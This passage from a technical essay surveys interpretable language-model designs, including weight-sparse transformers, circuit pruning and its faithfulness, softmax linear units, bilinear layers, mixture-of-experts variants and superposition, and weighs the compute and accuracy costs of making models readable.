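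Backpack language models, introduced in 2023, give each token several "sense vectors" instead of using a list of named concepts. People can inspect these vectors to see the different ways the token affects a prediction. This design avoids the expense of labelling a training corpus, but people have to work out what each vector stands for. In that respect, sense vectors are more like Steerling's unnamed concepts than its named ones.

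PRISM (2026) resembles ProtoPNet, the image classifier that compares parts of a photograph with stored examples. It builds each prediction from a small number of learned prototypes, each tied to a group of similar training examples. The weights on the prototypes can't be negative, so one prototype can't cancel another the way Steerling's concepts can. A user can look up the training examples behind a prediction about 500 times faster than with influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if a particular example were missing from its training data. This speedup doesn't show how well PRISM predicts text. PRISM can also treat two passages as similar when a person would see nothing in common between them, a problem it shares with ProtoPNet.

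## Can a language model's internal computation be made readable, and at what cost?

Steerling's concept layer does not make the computation in the model's 32 transformer layers readable. Researchers can make this kind of computation readable, but so far only in small models and for simple behaviours. The most thorough method needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a standard model of the same ability. Designs that restrict the network less need much less compute, but they leave more of the computation unreadable.

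### Training with most weights at zero

In a standard transformer, each neuron (a unit in a feed-forward layer) has thousands of connections. It also usually takes part in several unrelated computations, because the layer stores more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to prevent this by training language models in which nearly all the weights are zero. A zero weight is a missing connection, so a person has few connections to trace for each neuron.

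The models have almost the same architecture as GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, and learn from Python code. Training works like this:

1. Start with a dense model and make an ordinary gradient-descent update.
2. Rank the entries of each weight matrix by size, ignoring their signs. Keep the largest and set the rest to zero.
3. Repeat after every update, gradually lowering the share of weights kept until halfway through training, then hold it constant.

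Suppose the training procedure keeps two of a matrix's four weights. If an update leaves them at 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and −0.1, it sets the last two to zero. The procedure still computes gradients for the zeroed weights, so one can become nonzero again if a later update makes it larger in magnitude than a weight that was kept. The sparsest models keep about one weight in 1,000. At each point in the network, the procedure also sets the smallest three quarters of the activations to zero.

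One component stays dense, a table that adjusts the score of every possible next token based only on the current token. People can read this table directly, and with it the sparse weights need not store which tokens commonly follow which.

### Isolating a circuit

Even the sparse models have far too many connections to read at once, so Gao and colleagues looked for the circuits behind particular behaviours. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. Their circuits consist of nodes joined by edges. A node is a single neuron, a single channel in an attention layer, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the list of numbers that passes through the network. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

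Their pruning method finds a small circuit for each task without changing the model's weights:

1. Give every node a switch. A node that is off always outputs its average activation over the training data.
2. Adjust the switches by gradient descent to minimise

   task loss + c × (number of nodes switched on)

3. Keep the smallest set of nodes that reaches a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the correct continuation.

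A switch that is either on or off has no useful gradient, so step 2 uses the gradient of a smooth curve instead. Gao and colleagues then test the circuit. The model should still do the task when everything outside the circuit is switched off, and it should fail when only the circuit is switched off.

### How one model closes a string

In Python, a string that opens with a single quotation mark must close with one, and the same goes for double marks. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Combining the paper with the company's plainer account, OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), it works as follows:

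1. The model converts the opening mark into numbers, with single and double marks in separate channels.
2. In the earliest feed-forward layer, one neuron is positive for either mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. Much later, an attention head (one of several units that work in parallel in an attention layer) copies information from earlier tokens to the current position. The "either mark" signal determines which token it copies from, and the "double or single" signal is what it copies.
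4. If the copied number is positive, the score for a closing double mark rises. If it is negative, the score for a closing single mark rises.

Step 3 uses the standard attention formula. If q is a number computed at the current position, and k_t and v_t are numbers computed at each earlier token t, then

weight on token t = e^(q·k_t) / Σ_s e^(q·k_s)

copied value = Σ_t (weight on token t) × v_t

Here k is the "either mark" signal and v is the "double or single" signal. Suppose q·k is 6 at the opening mark and 0 at 20 other tokens. The opening mark gets 95% of the weight, so if v is +1 there and 0 at the other tokens, the copied value is 0.95.

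This description treats q as a constant, which Gao and colleagues tested by fixing q at one value throughout the training data. This raised the model's loss by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 when they set q to zero, so the constant reproduces about 82% of what q contributes. Some nodes in the circuit have the same meaning across all the training data but others do not, so the circuit explains how the model closes strings without fully explaining every neuron involved.

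Another circuit allowed a stronger test, because Gao and colleagues could use it to predict the model's mistakes. The model must close a nested list (a list inside another list) with two brackets instead of one. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. But the average also depends on length, so two open brackets give 0.10 over 20 tokens and only 0.02 over 100. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would close a long nested list with only one bracket, and that stray open brackets in a comment would make it close a simple list with two. Both predictions were correct. Long nested lists caused the same mistake in the complete model and in dense models of similar ability, so the dense models may use a similar method.

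These are favourable cases, because Gao and colleagues picked three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day of a researcher's work on each. The main channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts left out of the description have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues could only partly explain the third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string.

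### Smaller circuits at a high price

Averaged over the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with comparable loss. Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed size makes circuits smaller but raises the loss. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes circuits smaller and lowers the loss, because the same number of connections can be spread over more neurons. More training data lowered the loss but generally made circuits larger.

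So readability and performance can improve together, but only if the model gets bigger. Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) describes larger sparse models, with 416 million weights. But even in the sparsest version, about 42 million weights, or one in ten, are nonzero, and the models were trained only to predict steps in computer-checked proofs.

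Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. If the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every year, sparse models would be about seven to ten years behind dense ones. Some of the inefficiency is avoidable. For example, many neurons stop contributing during training, and a later reimplementation trained about three times faster. But current chips are much slower at irregular sparse arithmetic than at dense arithmetic, and Gao and colleagues think networks like theirs are unlikely ever to be nearly as efficient as dense ones. They consider it infeasible to train the most capable models this way. In the forum post announcing the work, they set a more modest goal of building a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, which dates from 2020.

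OpenAI, a leading laboratory, built a readable architecture, measured its efficiency and concluded that it could not compete with standard ones. This supports the argument from non-adoption fairly directly, but the result applies only to networks with unstructured sparse weights, and OpenAI hopes for more efficient ways to train interpretable models.

### Do the circuits describe the whole model?

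A small circuit is useful only if the full model works the same way. Drori tested this in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), using sparse models trained on simple stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one, as Gao and colleagues had found. On the third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only some of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

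Drori then gave the pruning method a nonsense task. After a male name the correct next word was "is", and after a female name it was "when". There was no reason for the model to contain a circuit for this, but pruning found one with about 30 nodes and over 95% accuracy. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes. Pruning can apparently build a new mechanism out of existing parts by switching off the parts that interfere.

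In another test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her". Drori pruned the model using only sentences with one male and one female name. In those sentences, a circuit can succeed by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name. Many of the pruned circuits seem to have done this, because they gave almost no probability to the correct pronoun when both names had the same gender. The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% in such cases, so it must have used a different method.

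Drori blames the pruning method for these failures and says they reveal little about sparse training. Drori also switched nodes off by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Zeroing usually gave smaller circuits, but Drori suspects that using averages might have given more faithful ones. A commenter on the post recommends switching off random or deliberately difficult subsets of nodes, so that errors can't cancel out. The 16-fold figure is uncertain until someone repeats the comparison with a stricter method. The bracket predictions are better evidence, because Gao and colleagues confirmed one of them on the complete model.

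### Explaining individual weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the pruning problem by studying one weight at a time over ordinary text. They set a weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change most. A language model then proposes short rules for those places, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". To test a rule, they remove the weight everywhere except where the rule applies:

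recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight only where the rule applies − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

Suppose the normal loss is 2.300, removing the weight raises it to 2.310, and restoring the weight only where the rule applies lowers it to 2.302, a recovery of 80% of the increase. A weight counts as interpretable if this recovery is at least 75% and restoring the weight only where the rule does not apply recovers no more than 25%. The rule must apply to at most half of all positions, because a rule that applied everywhere would pass automatically.

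| Model | Share of nonzero weights that pass on one new text sample | Share that pass reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

An earlier version of the work, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reported rates similar to those in the middle column. The stricter test lowered the dense models' rates most, so many of their apparent explanations were probably due to chance. The current abstract gives 12 to 31% for sparse models, which matches neither column. The reliable rates of 10 to 15% are the safer estimate, and they rise to about a quarter among the weights with the largest effects.

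These rates are probably too low, because the rules can refer only to nearby tokens. For example, a weight that matters whenever the text is about a person would fail. The rates also vary by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the rules, although the sparse models stay ahead in every case. Even a rule that passes describes only when a weight matters and leaves its contribution unexplained. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that most parameters in a sparse model have an explanation if zeros count as explained, but this is not very informative, since the model's behaviour comes entirely from the nonzero weights.

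### Using a sparse model to explain a dense one

Sparse models might help people understand dense ones even if they need too much compute to deploy. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an already trained dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two before each layer. During training, they penalised inaccurate translations. They also ran inputs through the early layers of one model and the later layers of the other, and trained the sparse model and the bridges to make the final prediction match the dense model's.

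In their main demonstration, Gao and colleagues changed the sparse model's "double or single" signal for a string that opened with a double mark, then used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both experiments used four-layer models, and each pair required training a sparse model, which is the compute-intensive step. Gao and colleagues suggest saving compute by training bridged models only on important behaviours, such as deception.

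A cheaper approach skips the sparse model. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, take a weight matrix W from a finished model and approximate it as the product of two mostly empty matrices, A and B. For a list of activations h,

hW ≈ hAB = Σ_i (h·a_i) b_i

Here a_i is a column of A and b_i is a row of B. Each term is a separate path that combines a few inputs into one number and passes it to a few outputs. Researchers can switch off any path without disturbing the others. Within a limit on the number of nonzero entries, the method fits A and B to minimise the average error on activations from sample text, so the approximation is best for inputs the model receives in practice.

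Yan and colleagues compared their method with transcoders, separate networks trained to imitate a layer. At nearly equal loss, their method generally found circuits with fewer connections and used less than 1% as much data. They applied it to a single matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters. In the much smaller GPT-2 Small, they replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices at once, but had to retrain the nonzero values to keep errors from accumulating.

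This is mainly post-hoc interpretation. If it works on whole large models, which nobody has shown yet, developers could keep their dense models and extract circuits as needed. A circuit with few connections may still be hard to understand, and an accurate copy of a large model may need many more nonzero weights than OpenAI's sparsest models have.

### Milder constraints

Other designs leave the weights dense and change how a layer combines its inputs. Softmax linear units, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), make the neurons in a layer compete. If neuron j has a weighted sum of x_j, its output is

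x_j × e^(x_j) / Σ_k e^(x_k)

For four neurons with sums of 4, 1, 1 and 1, the outputs are about 3.5, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04. A signal gets through much better when concentrated in one neuron than when spread over several, so training is pushed towards giving each concept its own neuron. Elhage and colleagues found that people could recognise a meaning in more of the neurons.

With this change alone, the models performed only as well as standard ones 30 to 50% smaller, and larger models lost more. Adding a normalization step after the new function, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard overall size, recovered nearly all of the lost performance. But this step can also enlarge the small outputs that the function had suppressed. Elhage and colleagues suspected that some features were passing through the layer in these small outputs, still spread over many neurons. If so, the model regained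 its performance partly by becoming less readable than it looked, much as concept bottlenecks do through leakage.

Bilinear layers make the weights easier to analyse. A standard neuron outputs zero whenever its weighted sum is negative, so nobody can tell from the weights alone when it will contribute. A bilinear neuron multiplies two weighted sums:

h_j = (Σ_i W_ji x_i) × (Σ_k V_jk x_k)

Multiplying this out gives a fixed coefficient for every pair of inputs. For example, (x_1 + x_2)(x_1 − x_2) is always x_1² − x_2². Pearce, Dooms and colleagues used this property in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) to find the input patterns that most affect a layer's output in image classifiers and small language models, without running the models on any data.

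Using multiplications of this kind seems to reduce performance only slightly. The variant in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* that is built from them needed about 4% more data at 500 million parameters. But a stack of layers is much harder to read than a single layer, because each layer doubles the number of inputs that can be multiplied together. After 12 layers, a single term can involve 4,096 factors, even before counting attention.

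Kolmogorov–Arnold networks learn a curve for every connection, and people can plot these curves. However, *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* cites a finding that larger versions often train unstably, need more compute and perform worse than standard networks.

If the modules ("experts") in a mixture-of-experts network are small enough, each might have a single recognisable subject. *Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) takes this idea furthest, with 262,144 experts per layer. Storing that many separately would be impractical, but one version of the design builds each expert by combining one of 512 first halves with one of 512 second halves, so it stores only 1,024 parts. The paper reports performance competitive with dense models of the same total size, up to 4.1 billion parameters. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues,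 2025) presents MoE-X, which favours experts with few active neurons, and reports that it predicts text better than GPT-2.

These models are among the best at matching standard ones, but they reveal less than a circuit does. A user can see which experts were active and look up the texts that usually activate them, but this doesn't show how experts in different layers combine to produce an answer. Because experts share halves, editing one may also affect others.

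### Separating the attention heads

Kerce and Fox's Dual-Stream Transformer splits the list of numbers that passes between layers into two parts, one that only attention layers can change and one that only feed-forward layers can change. It also limits how attention heads mix the content they copy. A matrix for mixing that content has 266,256 entries in a standard transformer with six heads and 516 numbers per token. In the version Kerce and Fox recommend, it has 36, one for each pair of heads, which a user can print as a small table.

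With this limited mixing, the loss was 2.5% higher than with dense mixing. When all the heads and the corresponding feed-forward sections were fully independent, it was 7.9% higher. These figures leave out the effect of splitting the stream, because the dense version also had two streams. In a separate experiment with a shorter training run, splitting the stream raised the loss from 2.58 to 2.67, or about 3.5%. If the two effects combine, the totals are about 6% and 12%. At the scaling exponent used earlier, that means roughly 2.7 and 6 times the compute, instead of the 1.5 and 3.6 times implied by the first two figures.

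The restrictions did make heads more specialised. In one independent version, a single head attended to the earlier word that a pronoun or description referred to in 48% of cases, compared with 25 to 30% for heads in the dense version. Increasing the number of heads from 4 to 16 made them more distinct and also lowered the loss by about 2%, so making heads more distinct doesn't always worsen performance.

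Kerce and Fox also sharpened attention in the trained models until each head copied almost entirely from one token. The loss rose by 16% with limited mixing, 20% with dense mixing, and 27% with independent heads. They take the models' resilience as a sign that the models learn discrete algorithms. But the densely mixed version was more resilient than the one with independent heads, so the test doesn't show that the restrictions cause it.

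Much of the model also remains opaque. Dense matrices still determine which tokens each head attends to, and the recommended version has dense feed-forward layers. Kerce and Fox warn that the penalty could grow with larger models and more varied text.

The table lists what each design makes readable and its cost. All the costs are the developers' own measurements except the bilinear estimate, which comes from a forum post.

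| Design | Scale tested | What becomes readable | Cost | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformer | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Circuits for a few simple coding tasks | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | Gao and colleagues |
| Sparse factors of a dense model | One matrix of a 27-billion-parameter model; all 48 in GPT-2 Small | Candidate circuits with few connections | Some approximation error; no sparse model to train from scratch | Yan and colleagues |
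| Softmax linear units | Up to 64 layers | The meaning of more individual neurons | Little with normalization; like a model 30 to 50% smaller without it | Elhage and colleagues |
| Bilinear layers | 500 million parameters for cost; smaller models for reading | Which pairs of inputs a layer combines | About 4% more data, with wide uncertainty | *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* |
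| Monet | 4.1 billion parameters | The subjects that activate each expert | Competitive with dense models of the same size | Park and colleagues |
| MoE-X | Models comparable to GPT-2 | The subjects that activate each expert | Better text prediction than GPT-2 | Yang and colleagues |
| Dual-Stream, limited mixing | 29 million parameters | How strongly each head affects each other head | 2.5% higher loss, or about 6% including the split | Kerce and Fox |
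| Dual-Stream, independent heads | 29 million parameters | The separate contribution of each head | 7.9% higher loss, or about 12% including the split | Kerce and Fox |

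## Why might a readable structure lower performance?

A readable structure can lower a network's performance by requiring more width, by excluding good solutions, or by running inefficiently on current chips. A structure excludes good solutions only when it doesn't fit the task, but no chip or training method can remove that limit. Much of the inefficiency from extra width and sparse connections arises because processors take as long to process a zero as any other number, so better tools could reduce it.

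### Five features in two dimensions

A feature is a property of the input that a network keeps track of, such as "this text is in French". In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Each feature has its own direction, a list of numbers w_i, and the layer's activations are the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value f_i of its feature:

h = Σ_i f_i w_i

If every direction has length 1, a later layer can read feature i by multiplying h by w_i:

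w_i · h = f_i + Σ_(j≠i) f_j cos θ_ij

Here θ_ij is the angle between directions i and j. The sum on the right is interference from the other features. It is zero if all the directions are at right angles to each other, but a space with m dimensions can contain at most m such directions.

Five features in two dimensions can have directions that point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72° apart and overlap by cos 72°, about 0.31. Non-neighbouring directions are 144° apart and overlap by about −0.81. Suppose only feature 1 is present, with a value of 1. The readings for the five features are then 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 from each and setting negative results to zero leaves 0.69, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Only feature 1 remains, and multiplying by 1.45 restores its value.

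This can go wrong when two features occur together. If features 1 and 3 are both present, the readings are 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5 and −0.5. The subtraction then leaves only feature 2, which was absent from the input. But if each feature independently occurs in 1% of inputs, two or more coincide in only about 0.1% of them. A layer that used its two dimensions for two of the features and ignored the rest would miss a feature in about 3% of inputs. If each feature occurred half the time, two or more would coincide in 81% of inputs, and the pentagon would often fail.

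*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a simpler case, in which two yes-or-no features share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. If each feature occurs with probability p, the expected squared error is 2p². Storing only one feature gives an error of p, so sharing the dimension is better whenever p is below one half. When p is 1%, sharing makes the error 50 times smaller.

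Networks learn such arrangements on their own during training. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic trained small networks to compress 20 features into five dimensions and then reconstruct them. A linear network stored only five features. Networks that could set negative outputs to zero stored more as the features became rarer, and eventually put all 20 in superposition.

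Sharing dimensions among features makes a layer harder to read. In the pentagon, each of the two dimensions responds to at least four of the five features, so neither has a simple name. Giving every feature its own dimension would take five dimensions instead of two. A matrix between two such layers would need 6.25 times as many weights, because its size grows with the square of their width. The difference is much greater in large layers. According to Shi and colleagues, if the number of features present at once stays fixed, the width needed to read them all with a single matrix grows only with the logarithm of the total number of features. With one dimension per feature, a thousand times as many features would need a thousand times the width.

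However, some of the mixing in real networks probably doesn't improve performance. Rotating two features that are at right angles makes both dimensions respond to both features without storing anything extra. Shi and colleagues also describe experiments in which neurons responded to several features because of the network's initial weights, even though the layer had room for all the features. Designers could in principle remove this kind of mixing without lowering performance.

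A layer in superposition can still be readable if people know the directions. Steerling's concept layer is in superposition, with 134,928 concept vectors in 4,096 dimensions, or about 33 per dimension. People can still look up which concepts are active, to the extent that the concepts' names are right. Only readability at the level of single neurons requires so much width.

### Superposition and scaling laws

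Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argue in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that superposition helps explain why larger language models have lower loss. They trained small networks to compress and restore artificial data in which some features were more common than others. They varied the amount of superposition by adjusting a training term that lengthens or shortens the feature directions.

With little superposition, the networks stored the most common features and ignored the rest, so the loss depended on how often the ignored features occurred. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^(−α), with α above 1, then in the ideal case the loss falls with width m as

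m^(−(α−1))

With strong superposition, the networks stored every feature, and most of the loss came from interference between features. When many directions are spread evenly in m dimensions, their squared overlaps average about 1/m, so the loss fell roughly in proportion to 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies. With α at 1.2, doubling the width would lower the loss by 13% without superposition and by half with strong superposition.

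If this carries over to language models, a network with one feature per dimension would fall further behind a standard network as both grew, which is the worst case for interpretable models. Liu and colleagues recommend encouraging superposition so that smaller models can match larger ones, but most designers of readable neurons are trying to reduce it.

Liu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as width to the power −0.91, close to the predicted −1. This is weaker evidence than the close match suggests, because they treated each token as one feature and examined only the final matrix. Their artificial networks also had no transformer layers. Wider language models are also deeper, so the exponent can't separate the effect of width from that of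 depth. Shi and colleagues accept the empirical connection but say the mechanism is still unproven. A better test would change the amount of interference in a language model and check whether its loss changed as predicted.

The prediction also applies only to designs that give up superposition. In small paired experiments by Guide Labs, the performance penalty from adding a concept layer didn't visibly grow with compute, but those models kept superposition in both the layer and the transformer beneath it.

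### When a constraint helps

Any architecture has an inductive bias, meaning that it and its training procedure favour some solutions over others. A requirement to be readable adds to this bias by ruling some solutions out. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, analyse the effect without defining interpretability. They start with a set of models H and suppose that somebody has judged which of them are interpretable. These form a smaller set, H_I. An algorithm then picks whichever model in the set makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. For either set, the error on new data has two parts:

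error = approximation error + estimation error

Approximation error is the lowest error that any model in the set achieves. Estimation error is the extra error from choosing a model with limited data. Restricting the choice to H_I can't lower the approximation error, since every model in H_I is also in H. But it often lowers the estimation error, because the algorithm has fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the data. Overall accuracy can therefore go up, go down or stay the same.

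An additive model facing an interaction shows how this works. Suppose an outcome depends on two yes-or-no columns, coded as +1 and −1, and that all four combinations are equally common:

y = a x_1 + b x_2 + c x_1 x_2 + noise

The product x_1 x_2 is +1 when the columns agree and −1 when they don't. Neither column alone gives any information about it, so a model that only adds up separate curves misses it entirely. Its squared error is higher by c², however much data it has. A model with a term for the pair avoids that error but has to estimate c from n cases, which adds about σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the noise. The extra term therefore helps only if

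c² > σ²/n

If c is 0.1 and σ² is 1, the term starts to help at about 100 cases. A table with 20 columns has 190 pairs, and an analyst who doesn't know which pair matters and includes them all adds about 190/n to the error. The plain additive model is then better until there are about 19,000 cases, even though it leaves out the pair that matters.

The benefit of a constraint thus shrinks as data accumulates, while the approximation error it causes remains. Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that once there is far more data than the larger set of models needs, restricting the choice to interpretable models leaves accuracy about the same or lowers it. This is one reason to expect readable structure to help more on a table of a thousand patients than in a language model trained on trillions of tokens.

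They also point out that clean data can favour the larger set of models even when data is limited. The usual bound on estimation error is proportional to √(C/n), where n is the number of cases and C is the set's capacity, a measure of how many different patterns its models can fit. The bound can improve to C/n if the set contains a nearly perfect model. With 10,000 cases and constants ignored, a set with a capacity of 100 and a nearly perfect model has a bound of 1%. A constrained set with a tenth of the capacity but no such model has a bound of 3.2%. This fits Rudin's view that complex models have a bigger advantage on problems without noise.

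### Are readable constraints like convolution?

A constraint can greatly improve performance, as convolution did for images. A convolutional layer applies one small detector at every position in a picture. For a black-and-white picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a dense layer with one output per pixel would have 2.5 billion weights, whereas a convolution with a 3-by-3 detector has nine. This convolution is equivalent to a dense layer in which most weights are zero and the rest repeat, so it is a restriction in the sense of H_I and H. The restriction helps because an edge or an eye looks much the same wherever it appears. ResNet-50 and most other standard image networks that interpretable classifiers have to match are convolutional.

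Convolution suits the structure of images, whereas designers choose readable constraints to suit the reader, for instance by keeping the number of variables small, naming them and making their effects add up. These constraints will help only where the task happens to have the same structure. Apparently the arthritis concepts for knee X-rays fit their task in this way and the bird attributes did not. For language, nobody has a list of concepts known to include everything that matters for predicting the next word.

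Convolution did not make image networks readable. Even if the right constraints exist for language, they may not make language models readable either. Some structures could still help both performance and readability, as extra attention heads did in Kerce and Fox's small transformers.

### When a readable model exists but is hard to find

According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability arises when no interpretable model is among the accurate ones. This account leaves out the difficulty of finding such a model. Dziugaite and colleagues cite an example from a textbook in which a perfect readable model exists but no known algorithm can find it efficiently.

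The readable model is a rule made of three alternatives, each a list of conditions, such as "(fever and cough) or (rash and no vaccination) or (headache and stiff neck)". Finding a low-error rule of this form is hard, even when one exists that fits the data perfectly. No algorithm can always do it in a time that grows only as a power of the number of variables, unless two classes of problems that most computer scientists believe to be different are the same.

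The problem becomes easy if the answer may take another form:

1. Rewrite the rule as a long list of requirements that must all hold. Each requirement takes one condition from each alternative and says that at least one of the three is true, for instance "fever or rash or headache".
2. List every possible requirement of this kind. With n yes-or-no variables there are 2n conditions, counting negations, and so at most (2n)³ requirements. For 20 variables that is 64,000.
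3. Discard every requirement that some positive training example violates, and keep the rest.

A computer can do this quickly. The resulting model predicts well with enough data, but it may contain thousands of requirements, so it is much harder to read than the original rule. It may also need more data, because the theoretical limit on the number of examples grows with n³ for the long list and with n for the short rule. Requiring the readable form here therefore reduces the data needed but makes the search take far longer, and a faster chip would not change how quickly the search time grows.

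This result makes 1a3orn's point about enormous decision trees more precise, since it shows that a short, accurate model can also be too hard to find. But the result is about the worst case, and CORELS shows that a search for readable rules can be quick on real tabular data. Nobody knows whether the search for a readable language model is closer to the worst case or to CORELS.

### Multiplying by zero

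Keeping only one weight in 1,000, as Gao and colleagues did in their sparsest models, should reduce the arithmetic a thousandfold, but with standard software it saves almost nothing. Modern graphics processors handle a matrix multiplication in blocks:

1. The chip copies a rectangular block of the matrix from its main memory into a small, fast memory.
2. Specialised units multiply whole blocks, with dimensions of up to 128 by 256, in one operation.
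3. The chip adds the results together, writes them back to main memory and moves on.

A 128-by-256 block contains 32,768 weights. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero and the nonzero weights are scattered at random, the block contains about 33 of them. The chance that it contains none is practically zero, so the chip can't skip any blocks and multiplies every zero in them.

The alternative is to multiply only the nonzero weights, one by one, on the chip's general-purpose units. On Nvidia's H100, these units perform about 60 trillion operations per second, compared with 989 trillion for the specialised ones. Fetching scattered numbers from memory slows them down further. Even so, Gao and colleagues found this method faster than dense multiplication when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero, although the speedup is far less than a thousandfold.

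Sparse weights speed up training less than they speed up running a finished model. In each training step, a layer needs three matrix multiplications of similar size. The first computes the layer's outputs, and the second and third compute how the loss depends on the layer's inputs and on its weights. Sparse weights simplify the first two. The third multiplies two dense matrices, and the training method needs the full result to decide which zeros should become nonzero. Even if the first two took no time, training would be only three times faster. The standard optimiser also keeps running averages for every weight, including the zeros, and Gao and colleagues found that storing fewer of them made training noticeably worse. They suggest using simpler optimisers and changing the set of nonzero weights less often, and they believe these problems can be solved.

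Some chips can multiply by sparse matrices faster when the zeros follow a regular pattern. The common version of this feature requires at least two zeros in every group of four weights and at best doubles the speed. In tests by Gao and colleagues, the speedup was usually smaller. A model that keeps one weight in 1,000 could use this feature, but it would still multiply by hundreds of zeros for every useful weight.

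A designer could instead remove whole blocks, which the chip can skip. But a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has only 512 blocks of 128 by 256, so keeping even one block keeps one weight in 512. Within that block, every input still connects to every output, which is what makes dense layers hard to trace. Mixture-of-experts networks make a similar compromise by skipping most experts but leaving the active ones dense. Gao and colleagues hope to make the weights inside each expert sparse.

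A chip designed for scattered weights would do better, but probably not as well as dense chips do on dense matrices. Gao and colleagues argue that any such chip must have wiring to send any weight to any arithmetic unit, which takes up space that a dense chip can use for more arithmetic. They conclude that sparse multiplication can never be as efficient per operation. A sparse chip could still be more efficient overall, because a sparse matrix needs far fewer operations. For example, a sparse chip that took 30 times as long per useful multiplication would still finish a matrix with one nonzero weight in 1,000 in 3% of the time a dense chip needs for a full matrix of the same size.

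### What an ideal chip would leave

How much of the cost of extra width would remain if chips could skip zeros? Suppose a layer has to compute a million ANDs, each true when two particular features are both present. About 1,415 input features are enough to form a million pairs. A readable layer could use one neuron per AND:

h = max(0, x_i + x_j − 1)

This takes a million neurons with two incoming weights each. The full matrix has 1.4 billion entries, of which 2 million are nonzero. A chip built for dense matrices would therefore do about 700 multiplications for each nonzero weight.

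According to Shi and colleagues, Adler and Shavit found that when a network shares neurons between ANDs, the number of neurons it needs grows only a little faster than the square root of the number of ANDs. But if the same architecture has to handle any list of ANDs, the information stored in its weights must grow at least in proportion to the length of the list. Sharing neurons this way, called superposition, therefore saves many neurons but few weights. On a chip that could skip zeros without overhead, the readable layer might need no more arithmetic than the shared one. However, the result holds only up to constant factors, the efficient shared design assumes that at most two inputs are active at once, and language models do much more than compute ANDs.

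Gao and colleagues improved their sparse models by widening them without adding nonzero weights, which supports the same conclusion. Their estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times the compute of dense ones may also include every multiplication by zero. If it does, and the models keep one weight in 1,000, they would do no more useful arithmetic than a dense model.

Better hardware might not remove the whole difference, because some sharing of neurons between concepts (superposition) may be useful anyway. Gao and colleagues still found concepts spread over several nodes in the circuits for more complex tasks, and they suggest that a small amount of superposition could be fundamentally useful. It is unclear how strongly training favours superposition. Shi and colleagues describe a network with 50 neurons that had to compute 100 simple functions. When trained on squared error, it computed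 only half of them. It shared its neurons among all 100 only when the training loss penalised large errors more heavily.

Even an ideal chip would not reduce approximation error, because the model performs worse whenever its readable structure leaves out something the task depends on, as the additive model leaves out the interaction. A designer can lower that error only by making the structure less restrictive or by finding one that fits the task better.

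## Would any equally capable model be as hard to understand?

A model that matched today's language models would have to contain far more knowledge than one person could read, whatever its architecture. But it would not necessarily be as hard to understand as a transformer, because people can navigate a large body of knowledge if it is clearly organised.

### The complexity of the world

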